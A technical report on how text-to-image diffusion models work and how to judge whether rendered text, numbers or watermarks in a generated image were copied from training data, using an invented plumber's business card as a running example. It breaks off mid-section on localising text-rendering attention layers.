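# Memorisation and verbatim reproduction in text-to-image diffusion models, and what rendered text and numbers reveal

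## How a text-to-image diffusion model works, and where a readable string can come from

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Since the early 2020s most such models have been diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove random noise from images. They make a new picture by starting from noise alone and removing it step by step. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Sometimes a generated picture contains something that existed before it, such as a photograph, a logo, a watermark or a telephone number. Tracing where that content came from requires a basic understanding of how the model works, because content can enter at several points between the prompt and the finished picture.

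### Learning to remove noise

Researchers have done much of their work on copying with Stable Diffusion, an openly released model. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model has 890 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 160 million captioned images. That is between five and six weights per image, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 values. The weights therefore cannot store the whole training set. They mostly hold patterns common to many images, and the copies that do turn up are exceptions.

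Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe that later systems vary. The training program takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws a field of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a schedule that the designers set in advance. It is close to 1 at $t=1$, so that $x_1$ is the picture with a faint grain, and almost 0 at $t=1{,}000$, where nothing visible of the picture remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs its estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The training loss is the average squared error of that estimate over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

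$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats. Ho and colleagues first derived a more complex loss with a separate weighting for each noise level, but dropping the weightings gave better pictures (3.17 against 13.51 on a standard quality score where lower is better). The simpler loss focuses training more on heavily noised images, which are harder to denoise.

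Nothing in $L$ rewards copying as such. But an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Writing $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's output, one can put it into the mixing equation in place of the true noise and solve for the picture:

$$\hat{x} = \left(x_t - \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right) \big/ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

When the noise is heavy, $x_t$ contains almost no trace of the original image, so an accurate $\hat{x}$ has to come from the weights and the caption. For most training images, the network relies on what similar pictures generally look like. For a few, mostly those that appear many times in the data, the weights store enough information to reconstruct the specific image.

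To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure random numbers with no image underneath, subtracts a fraction of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and moves down one level:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the small share of noise that the schedule adds at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $t$, and $z$ is the fresh noise, with strength $\sigma_t$. Later methods skip most of the thousand levels and commonly use fifty steps. The starting noise is the seed. A new seed usually gives a visibly different picture for the same prompt, so near-identical pictures from unrelated seeds suggest memorisation. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee,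 2025) describes memorisation in these terms.

### Latents, words and guidance

Running the network on 786,432 values at every step takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an encoder network that compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder network that turns a latent back into pixels. Noising and denoising happen entirely on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion works this way, with a latent grid an eighth of the picture's width and height.

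The decoder affects how well a generator renders text. *i1*, an openly published recipe for building an image generator, compares several of these encoder-decoder pairs. One of them, VA-VAE, corrupted letters when it compressed and restored a picture of a page, with no generation involved, while the pairs from two leading models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, restored the same letters faithfully. A generator that used VA-VAE also did much worse on a test of long rendered text. *i1* (2026) attributes these failures to VA-VAE's training on ImageNet, a photograph collection with little writing in it. A misshapen digit is therefore weak evidence about where the digit came from, since a poor decoder can spoil a correct one.

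The prompt enters through a text encoder, a language network that turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. In the design of Rombach and colleagues the image network consults these lists through cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a query $Q$, each word produces a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the position receives a mixture of the values in proportion to how well its query fits each key:

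$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $d$ the length of the key lists. The training loss stays the same except that the network now also receives the encoded caption.

The text encoder may do less of the interpreting than its size suggests. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) found that the meanings of single words, each tagged with its position in the sentence, were enough to keep the pictures faithful to the prompt without making them look worse. The image network had to work out the rest of the meaning. The result covers only transformer-based models, but it suggests that the link between a phrase and a stored picture lies mainly in the image network.

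One more setting, guidance, decides how strongly the prompt pulls. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, randomly discarded the class label that accompanied some of the training images, and text-to-image models do the same with captions, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and without one. At generation time the program combines the two predictions:

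$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With $w=0$ this is the ordinary prediction. A larger $w$ pushes each step further in the direction that the prompt adds, which improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. Stable Diffusion users usually quote $1+w$, and 7.5 is a typical value. Guidance also contributes to copying. Assuming the network makes the best possible predictions, Kim and colleagues show that guidance multiplies a training image's difference from the average training image by $1+w$ if the prediction with the prompt already matches that image at the first step. The exaggerated prediction then affects the input to every later step.

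### What newer models change

Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, changed two things that most leading models have since taken up. The noising path became a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction of that line instead of the noise:

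$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

A straight path needs fewer steps to retrace. The other change is in how the network combines text and image. Esser and colleagues cut the latent into two-by-two patches, treat each patch as a token (the unit that a transformer network processes), and put the image and text tokens into one sequence. Each kind has its own weights, but in the attention operation every token can draw on every other, so information flows both ways between text and image. Under cross-attention, the encoded prompt stays fixed while the image changes. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) credits the two-way arrangement with better spelling and lettering in pictures.

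Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, compared ten technical reports from the year to April 2026 and found that straight-path training and joint text-image transformers were close to standard. They also report that many systems accept reference pictures, which enter the network as additional tokens, and that many use a separate language model to rewrite a short request into a long, detailed one before it reaches the generator. Both features bear on where a string may originate. Some current systems are not pure diffusion models. They predict image tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words, or use such a predictor to plan the picture and a diffusion component to render it. The makers of the strongest closed systems disclose little about how those systems work.

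### Four origins of a string

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a plumber's business card, and the card includes a ten-digit telephone number that the user did not supply. The digits could have come from the input, from a particular training image, or from a convention that many training images share, or they could have no specific source.

A readable string commonly comes from the input. Someone asks for a poster that reads "Jazz Night, 8 pm", and the generator renders those words. The user of the business card typed no number, but the generator's input can also include an uploaded picture, instructions that the service adds without showing the user, and whatever the rewriting model put into the expanded prompt. If that model made up a number to fill out the description, the image generator copied the number from its input, even though the user first saw it on the card.

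People worry most about readable strings that come from a particular training image. In the clearest known example of a model reproducing such an image, Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the name of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, and got back her Wikipedia photograph almost unchanged. Lettering can be reproduced in the same way, and 14% of the images they extracted from the model were logos or posters. For the business card, the equivalent would be a photograph of one real plumber's card, memorised closely enough for the model to reproduce its digits.

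A model can also copy an element that many training images share by convention. Print-on-demand shops use software that pastes thousands of designs onto the same product photograph, so a training set scraped from the web contains many copies of that photograph that differ only in the design. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, used this repetition to extract copied elements with ordinary shopping phrases. In one model, the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person, though the prompt describes only a shirt. A model could plausibly memorise a card template with the same specimen number on every sample in the same way, in which case the number on the plumber's card would be the template's specimen number, not a real plumber's.

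A model can also invent a readable string. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models on pictures of four handwritten digits, two above and two below, in which the upper pair always had the same sum as the lower pair. They held back 200 of the 670 combinations that obey this rule. Both types of network soon drew clean digits, but for a long stretch of training most of their combinations broke the rule. By the end, the older convolutional network obeyed it in 20.6% of its pictures, compared with 6.7% expected from random digits, and the transformer obeyed it in about 90%. Neither had learned the rule, however. Fewer than 0.5% of the pictures showed a valid combination from outside the training set, so almost all of the transformer's correct answers were repeats of combinations it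 had been trained on.

The cause, according to Lu and colleagues' measurements, is that each digit's region of the picture depends mostly on itself. Early in training, the network in effect draws four digits independently, even when its architecture gives every region access to the others. These were toy models without prompts, and a large generator has a much easier task when its prompt supplies the headline to print. Producing a telephone number that the prompt doesn't supply is closer to the toy case, but telephone numbers follow so few rules that ten digits drawn independently look as plausible as ten copied ones.

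A single card can mix these origins. The firm's name may come from the prompt and the layout from a template, while the number may be invented, so finding the origin of one part does not establish where the others came from.

### Memorisation and its neighbours

In this report, a model has memorised a particular training image if its weights store enough about the image for the model to reproduce it, or an identifiable part of it. Extraction means getting the stored image or string out of the model. A model may have memorised an image even if no prompt anyone has tried extracts it.

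Nasr and colleagues make extraction exact. A training image $x$ is extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive $x$ as input, produces a picture $\hat{x}$ within a chosen distance $\delta$ of it. They measure distance by comparing the pictures value by value over all $d$ values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{d}}$$

Under the condition on the procedure, redrawing a photograph that the user has just uploaded is input copying and does not count as extraction, however exact the result. A picture is a near-copy if it lies within distance $\delta$ of its source or if a person would call the two the same image. For Stable Diffusion, $\delta$ was set at 0.15. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02, and the Lotz portrait was 0.031 from its source.

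When they prompted the same model for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly recognisable as him. But the four nearest training images all lay more than 0.3 away, and the picture was not a near-copy of any of them, so it does not count as memorised under the definition above. The model presumably learned to draw Obama from many pictures of him. Nasr and colleagues call their definition conservative and add that a new, recognisable picture of a real person can still harm that person's privacy.

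Imitating a style is even further from copying an image. A picture in a painter's style may share its palette and brushwork with the painter's whole body of work and have no single source. Style imitation and the Obama portrait both show that a model has learned about something, but not that it has stored an image.

A distance measured over whole images can miss a copied string. If the plumber's card showed a stored number in a new typeface on a new background, its distance from the source photograph could be as large as in the Obama case, even though all ten digits matched. The definition of memorisation therefore has to include identifiable parts of an image.

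Template memorisation is the reproduction of a fixed layout or part that many training images share, while the rest of the picture varies. Papers distinguish it from exact copying in different ways. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) contrasts near-identical copies of specific training images with close matches that vary in ways that do not change the meaning. *Finding NeMo* (2024) takes prompts already known to trigger memorisation and generates ten pictures from each. It labels a prompt verbatim if the best match to the original scores above 0.7 on a copy-detection scale, and template otherwise, so the template class may also include poor copies. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) adds an intermediate class, in which one prompt can reproduce any of several training images.

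*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 on prompts that earlier researchers had listed as memorised. Of 1,576 generated pictures, 1,184 closely resembled some image on the list of candidates, but only 40 resembled the image that the earlier researchers had matched to their prompt. The candidates fell into groups of similar images, the largest of which had 65 pictures of one room with different floorings, and a prompt reproduced the room but not the particular floor. A check against one supposed original therefore certified none of the images as memorised, although most of the generated pictures were copies.

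An image is a member if it was in the training set. Membership inference tests for this, usually by measuring how well the model removes noise from the image. A near-copy too specific to arise by chance implies that the source, or a duplicate of it, was a member. Most members are never reproduced, so membership does not imply that the model will output a copy. Even proof that a photograph of the plumber's real card was in the training data would not show that the model took the number from it.

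## Judging the text and numbers in an image: when they point to copying

The plumber's business card, the invented example from the previous section, carries a telephone number that the user did not supply. Many people would take that as a sign of copying. Spelled out, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The string is specific: few independent sources would produce it by chance.
2. It was not in the input.
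3. The model would hardly have invented it.
4. So it came from the training data.

The conclusion follows if the three premises hold, but people tend to accept all three too quickly. Even if they do hold, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a number "from the training data" could come from a photograph of one real plumber's card or be a specimen number that appears on thousands of card templates.

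### Chance matches

A ten-digit string has 10 billion possible values. If an image generator picks each digit independently and evenly, the number on a generated business card has a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching a given telephone number. A plumber who finds his own number on a generated card therefore has good reason to suspect copying.

Someone who goes looking for matches is in a different position. A person who generates $n$ images, each with one number, and checks them against a list of $m$ real numbers makes $nm$ comparisons. With $N$ equally likely numbers, the expected count of chance matches is

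$$E = \frac{nm}{N}$$

With a million images and a list of 100,000 numbers, the expected number of chance matches is $10^6 \times 10^5 / 10^{10} = 10$. The probability of finding no match is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. An audit of that size will almost certainly find real people's numbers in the output, even if the generator has memorised nothing.

The figure of 10 billion also overstates the range. In North America neither the area code nor the three digits after it can begin with 0 or 1, which leaves about 6.4 billion numbers. A generator that has learned this pattern would produce about 16 chance matches in the same audit. If the prompt mentions a town and the generator has learned the town's area code, only the last seven digits can vary, which leaves about 8 million numbers. If subscribers hold half of those, about half of all invented numbers would belong to someone. Reaching someone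 at the number on the card is therefore weak evidence that the generator copied it.

Bank card numbers have a built-in check against typing errors, but a number that passes is not necessarily a real one. The check doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds the results to the other digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one last digit gives such a total, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes.

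A number is much stronger evidence of copying when it has to agree with something else in the picture. Suppose the plumber's card names a real firm and shows that firm's actual number. An invented number could then match only one value by chance, instead of any of 100,000. Even if the generator always got the area code right, that would happen once in 8 million cards. An audit of a million cards that compared each one only with the firm it names would find 0.125 chance matches on average.

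Bayes' rule puts both kinds of evidence on one scale:

$$\text{odds of copying after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{invented})}$$

If, for illustration, one generated card in a million carries a copied number, the odds of copying start at about 1 in a million. A real bank card number always passes the check and an invented one passes a tenth of the time, so a valid number raises those odds tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000. The right telephone number beside the right name multiplies the odds by up to 8 million, which would raise them from 1 in a million to as much as about 8 to 1 in favour of copying.

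That calculation compares copying only with random invention. A language model that expands the user's prompt may have learned the firm's number from web pages and added it to the prompt. The digits would then be correct even though they did not come from a training image.

All of this depends on reading the string correctly, and software can report misspellings that aren't there or miss real ones. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, checked 128 generated pictures by hand after scoring them with optical character recognition (OCR, software that reads text in images). When the software reported a misspelling, the word was actually correct 9% of the time for one generator and 34% of the time for another. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, a test of image generators with 4,000 prompts, warn that vision-language models,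 which answer questions about pictures, often read a misspelled word as the correct one. Such a model could misread a nearly matching number on the card as an exact match. For a single disputed string, a person should copy out the digits, ideally before seeing the number they might match.

### Digits that are not random

The calculations so far assume that every number is equally likely, but some numbers appear in real pictures far more often than others. The North American telephone system reserves 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction. Designers fill card templates with 123-456-7890. Payment companies publish test card numbers such as 4111 1111 1111 1111, which pass the check described above but belong to nobody. A generator trained on pictures of cards and forms has probably seen these numbers far more often than any real person's number.

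The same effect appears with clock hands. Advertisers usually photograph watches at about ten past ten, and image generators have tended to draw that time even when the prompt asks for another. It also happens with colour. When Liang and colleagues asked for a white tennis ball, GPT-Image-2, one of OpenAI's generators, still drew the usual yellow-green one. That error does not suggest that it copied a particular photograph.

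Uneven digits change the arithmetic considerably. If $p_i$ is the probability that a generator writes number $i$, two independent cards agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

which equals $1/N$ only when all $N$ numbers are equally likely. If a generator puts 123-456-7890 on one card in a hundred, two cards agree at least once in 10,000 tries. That is a million times as often as with even digits.

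This matters for one of the most useful tests, running the same prompt again with new seeds. Suppose the user of the plumber's card generates twenty more, and six of them show the original number. Twenty cards form 190 pairs, so if the generator drew seven free digits afresh each time, the chance that any two cards matched would be about 1 in 42,000. Six cards with the same number therefore rule out independent invention.

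The same number appearing on six of twenty cards does not yet establish that the model memorised a photograph, because a placeholder that the model puts on 30% of its cards would appear about as often. Searching for the number should distinguish the two cases, since a placeholder appears in many templates and tutorials, while a subscriber's number should lead to one business. A number would also recur if the service reused one expanded prompt containing it for all twenty cards, and the next section explains how to check for this.

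A generator can also repeat a misspelling because it lacks information about how the word is spelled. Liu and colleagues generated four images for each word they tested, and generators with one kind of text encoder misspelled at least 10% of the most common words in all four. They found that many words stayed wrong however many images they generated. An odd spelling that appears on every card may therefore reflect a gap in the text encoder, which makes it weaker evidence of copying than a correct number that appears on every card.

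### Text that nobody typed

The second premise, that the string was not in the input, is harder to establish than it was a few years ago, because many services now add words to the user's prompt. Liang and colleagues' results include a good test of the effect of these additions. On 2,000 prompts that request lettering, half in Chinese and half in English, they measured the share of characters in the picture that were legible, whatever they spelled, how closely all the text in the picture matched all the text in the prompt, and the share of requested pieces of text that appeared without an error. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

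| Generator | Legible characters | Similarity to requested text | Requested pieces exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream-4.5 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Nano-banana-2 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Ernie-Image-Turbo, prompt expansion off | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Ernie-Image-Turbo, prompt expansion on | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The two rows for Ernie-Image-Turbo are the most informative because the generator is the same in both. Switching on automatic prompt expansion left the share of correct pieces at 0.56 but cut the similarity score from 0.70 to 0.60. Extra text has this effect because it leaves the requested words intact but makes the picture as a whole less like the request. GPT-Image-2 and Nano-banana-2, a Google generator, also had low similarity scores despite getting more than half of the requested pieces exactly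 right, and Liang and colleagues attribute those low scores to extra text.

Services have good reason to keep expanding prompts with a capable language model. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of prompts at the limits of what current generators can do, tested GPT-Image-2.5 with and without a language model to rewrite the request. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score under strict marking from 14.9 to 33.0, while PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller specialised rewriter, made almost no difference. Rewriting is also one way for an unrequested telephone number to end up on the plumber's card.

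Generators also add text on their own. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows a competing model, Wan2.7 Pro, ignoring the Chinese text in the prompt and filling the picture with unrelated content. Developers pick such examples to make their own system look good, so this one doesn't show how often this happens.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) tests how much private information software can infer from social media posts. The researchers wrote posts for 50 fictional users and illustrated them with generated images. Seven annotators went through every image and, among other tasks, marked text on receipts, badges, signs and documents for separate correction if it was unreadable or contained "unintended identifiers". Unplanned names and numbers were apparently common enough to need a procedure. The annotators' job was to clean up the images, so their work does not show whether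 any of these identifiers belonged to a real person.

The fact that the user's prompt for the plumber's card did not include a telephone number is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it appears. Business cards have telephone numbers, and a card without one would arguably be worse.

### How generators learned to spell

The third premise, that the model is unlikely to have invented the string, was easier to defend when early generators could barely render text. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 2.1 listed an inability to render legible text among the model's limitations. If such a model produced a crisp, correctly spelled phrase that nobody had requested, it was unlikely to have composed the phrase letter by letter, so a frequently repeated training image was a plausible source.

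Liu and colleagues traced much of the bad spelling to the text encoder. Most encoders of that period were character-blind, meaning that they cut text into common chunks, often whole words, and looked each chunk up in a table by its number. The encoder might receive "stomach" as a single number, with no information that the word begins with an s. DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all used encoders of this kind.

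Liu and colleagues first measured the effect without images. They gave an encoder one word at a time and trained a small decoder to spell the word from the encoder's output. With T5-XXL, the encoder in Imagen, the decoder could spell only 66% of the most common English words. With ByT5-XXL, a related encoder that reads text byte by byte, it could spell 98%. T5 has trouble with common words because 87% of them are single chunks in its table, so its input doesn't include their spelling.

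They then trained image generators that differed only in the encoder. Each one drew four pictures of a sign for each of 500 words, and OCR software scored the results. Character-aware encoders raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The character-blind generators made mistakes that suggest guessing from meaning, such as "fighted" for "fought". Generators with the character-aware encoder still dropped or merged letters, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the image network.

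Text rendering has since improved quickly but unevenly. For *STRICT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten generators for a typed page containing a passage from Wikipedia. They read each page with OCR and counted the edits needed to turn the result into the requested passage, scaled from 0 for identical texts to 1. On English passages of 50 to 800 characters, the generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.03 and 0.10, but its score worsened to 0.65 at 5,000 characters. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on everything from 5 to 300 characters. Almost all of the generators failed on Chinese, and even GPT-4o did poorly.

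Part of the error in those scores is unrelated to spelling. Given a long passage, several models drew a scene on the same subject instead of a page of text. Most diffusion models in the test also scored much lower on passages longer than about 200 characters. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the 77-token limit of CLIP, a widely used text encoder, which suggests that the end of a long passage never reached the image network.

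By 2026 an openly documented model could render shorter text well. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that its generator got 87.5% of words right on CVTG-2K, a benchmark whose pictures each contain two to five pieces of text. Accuracy fell only from 89.2% with two pieces to 85.7% with five. Small print is still difficult. In Liang and colleagues' test, no generator scored above 0.55 for character-level accuracy on English software interfaces, which pack many small words together.

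This progress has made legible text weaker evidence of copying. By Bayes' rule, legibility points to copying only to the extent that copied text is legible more often than invented text. The ratio of those two rates can be large for a generator that almost never writes clean text unaided. The leading generators in the table above draw about 90% of their characters legibly, so the ratio would be about 1.1 even if copied text were always perfect. A neat telephone number from a current system is therefore to be expected whether the model copied it or made it up.

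The age of the generator therefore matters when someone examines a suspicious image. Clean text that the prompt didn't request deserves more attention when it comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or models built on it, which people still use, than when it comes from GPT-Image-2.5. Long passages of clean small print remain somewhat unusual even from the best systems.

### The Getty Images watermark

Watermarks are an unusual kind of text to use as evidence of copying, since almost nobody asks for one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came across them while looking for memorisation in *MMDT*, a broad set of safety tests for image and language models. They drew 10,000 items at random from a filtered version of LAION-2B, the web-scraped collection behind many image generators, and used name-recognition software to pick out 994 pictures with captions related to people. They used each caption as a prompt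 and compared the generated pictures with the original. They made three pictures per caption with open models and, to save money, one with OpenAI's DALL·E models.

Close copies of individual photographs were not evident, but six open models produced pictures with the words "Getty Images", the watermark the photo agency puts on its previews. DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Kandinsky 3 did not, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the developers of these three had cleaned the data or adjusted the models afterwards.

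The first and third premises are well supported here. A model does not invent the name of a particular company and draw it as a mark across a photograph. The second premise is less secure, because the prompts were real captions, and captions of press photographs often credit the agency. If a caption contained the words "Getty Images", the model could have drawn the mark because it took the prompt too literally. Repeating the test with every agency name removed from the captions would show whether the mark appears without that prompting.

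Even when the caption did not mention the agency, a Getty watermark does not show that the generated photograph underneath resembles any particular preview. The same watermark lies over an enormous number of previews, and a model can learn it from all of them together, as it learns any other shared template. The mark is good evidence that the training data contained watermarked Getty previews, but copies of these also circulate on blogs and forums, so the mark alone cannot establish where the developer obtained them. Getty Images has taken Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to court partly over such marks, and a later section covers the judgment.

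Xu and colleagues report no rate for the watermarks. Their description would fit a handful of marked pictures or hundreds, out of 2,982 for each open model. They found no watermarks from DALL·E, but that result rests on a third as many pictures, minus those for the prompts the models refused, which were fewer than one in ten. If an event does not occur in 994 independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An open model with that rate would be expected to produce about nine marked pictures. The study also has no comparison mark, such as a fictitious agency's logo, to show how often a generator adds agency-like lettering of any kind.

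The same study uses CLIP, a network that compares the content of images, to rank generators by how similar their pictures are to the originals. This ranking adds little to the evidence on copying, because a generator that follows the caption closely will also score well. If the caption describes a man in a blue suit at a lectern, the generated pictures will resemble the original photograph whether or not it was in the training data.

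### Realistic numbers counted as leaks

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark meant to test whether image generators produce "remembered privacy information in their training dataset". At first sight, this is the test needed for the plumber's card. The prompts describe private documents about individuals or organisations, such as a photo of a bank card with its number showing, or a document with the names and driving licence numbers exposed in a data breach at Uber.

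A vision-language model then answers three yes-or-no questions about each picture. Is the main object there? Do words or numbers appear where the description calls for them? Are they in the correct format and meaningful enough that they could match real private information? The last question is meant to exclude obvious nonsense, such as a card number of all zeros. A picture counts as a leak if all three answers are yes, and the generator's privacy score is the percentage of pictures that are not leaks.

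HunyuanDiT, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, had the lowest score for individuals, 62.5, so 37.5% of its pictures counted as leaks. DALL·E 3 scored 72.22 for individuals and 59.38 for organisations. Huang and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 3's filters protect people better than companies.

None of the three questions involves the training data. Nobody checked whether a number on a generated bank card had appeared in a training picture or belonged to anyone. A generator that had never seen a real bank card number would fail the test as badly as one that had memorised thousands, provided it could draw sixteen plausible digits. Adding the card-number check described earlier would make the test stricter, but one random number in ten would still pass that check.

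The privacy score also depends on how well a generator renders text. Huang and colleagues tried to allow for this by judging leaks only in pictures that follow the description, but their formula divides the leaks by all pictures, so a picture with illegible digits still improves the score. They attribute Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's relatively good score for individuals to stronger protection. However, the related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could barely write a readable line in Zhang and colleagues' test, and a similar weakness in the Turbo model would improve its privacy score without any protection. If that is the explanation, generators will appear to leak more as their spelling improves, even if they memorise nothing new.

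The benchmark measures how readily a generator will draw a convincing bank card or confidential document on request, which matters to anyone worried about forgery. It also shows that realistic numbers are common in generated documents, so a realistic number on the plumber's card is weaker evidence of copying.

### A count that is still missing

No research group appears to have published a systematic count of how often generators reproduce strings from their training images. The nearest figure comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, in which Carlini and colleagues found that logos and posters made up 14% of the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion. Because they counted copied images, they would have missed a copied telephone number in an otherwise new picture.

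Such a count would be laborious but possible for a model with public training data. Researchers would have to read the text in the training images, and much of the collection may contain some. Liu and colleagues found text in about 71 of 100 random images from LAION-400M, an earlier collection. The researchers would then generate a large number of pictures, read the text in those too, and look for strings that occur in both. Many strings would match by chance at that scale. With a million telephone numbers from the training images and a million generated cards, the formula above gives 100 chance matches if every digit is equally likely, and placeholders would add many more. The researchers would therefore need a second list of a million similar numbers from outside the training data, to see how many matches arise without copying. The section on similarity scores explains how to build such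 controls.

Planting known strings in the training images would give a cleaner test. *SolidMark* (2025) already uses artificial marks to measure memorisation image by image, and the same idea would work with digits. Researchers could print a different random ten-digit number on each of 10,000 training images, train a generator on them and count how many of the numbers it later produces. Chance alone would produce an average of one match per million generated numbers, so any clear excess would have to come from memory. The experiment could also show how often an image must repeat before its digits become retrievable. Without such a measurement, the starting odds in Bayes' rule remain a guess, and even a strong match, such as the right number beside the right name, gives only a rough probability of copying.

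## Checking whether the string came from the user's own input

The odds in the previous section compare copying from the training data with random invention, so they mean little until someone has ruled out the input as the source of the string. In the invented example of the plumber's business card, that means checking everything the generator received, not only what the user typed.

### What the generator receives

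The first place to look is the visible prompt and everything the user entered earlier in the conversation. People can forget that they pasted in an email with a signature line ten messages earlier.

Many services then rewrite the prompt. When a chat model calls OpenAI's developer image tool, the model automatically revises the user's wording. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter, and the revised prompt adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming.

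Companies also add instructions that users never see. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would show more diverse people, without saying how. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts, and the generator had nothing else to write on the sign. OpenAI was more open about a later version of this practice, stating in its *DALL E 3 System Card* that it tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe a wider range of people.

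Earlier conversations can also enter the input. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo of his dog and asking for a pelican costume. The resulting image showed the dog in costume in front of a large "Half Moon Bay" sign that he had not requested. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

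A chatbot's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. A summary of past chats, which ChatGPT apparently inserts into each new conversation, is better evidence. Willison got ChatGPT to print his, and it listed Half Moon Bay as his home and pelicans as an interest. He doesn't report repeating the request with the memory switched off, which would have tested this directly. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter who is no longer married asked for a portrait based on ChatGPT's memories and got one with a wedding ring. The ring may reflect an outdated memory, or the generator may often put rings on adults.

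A string in an image can now also come from a web page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can use live web search while making an image. If someone asks such a system to make a card for a named plumbing firm, it could look up the firm's real number and print it, with no training image involved.

The input can also include pictures that the user uploaded or that the generator made earlier in the conversation. By default, the model behind OpenAI's tool chooses whether to make a new image or edit an existing one, so a number on the third version of a card may have been carried over from the first.

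### How the string gets into the picture

If the string is in the text that reaches the generator, it enters the picture through attention. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) measured how few attention layers carry it. They gave a generator one prompt, such as a sign that says "boys", and saved the keys and values that each attention layer computed from the text. They then generated a picture from a prompt with a different word, such as "girls", and swapped in the saved keys and values one layer at a time.

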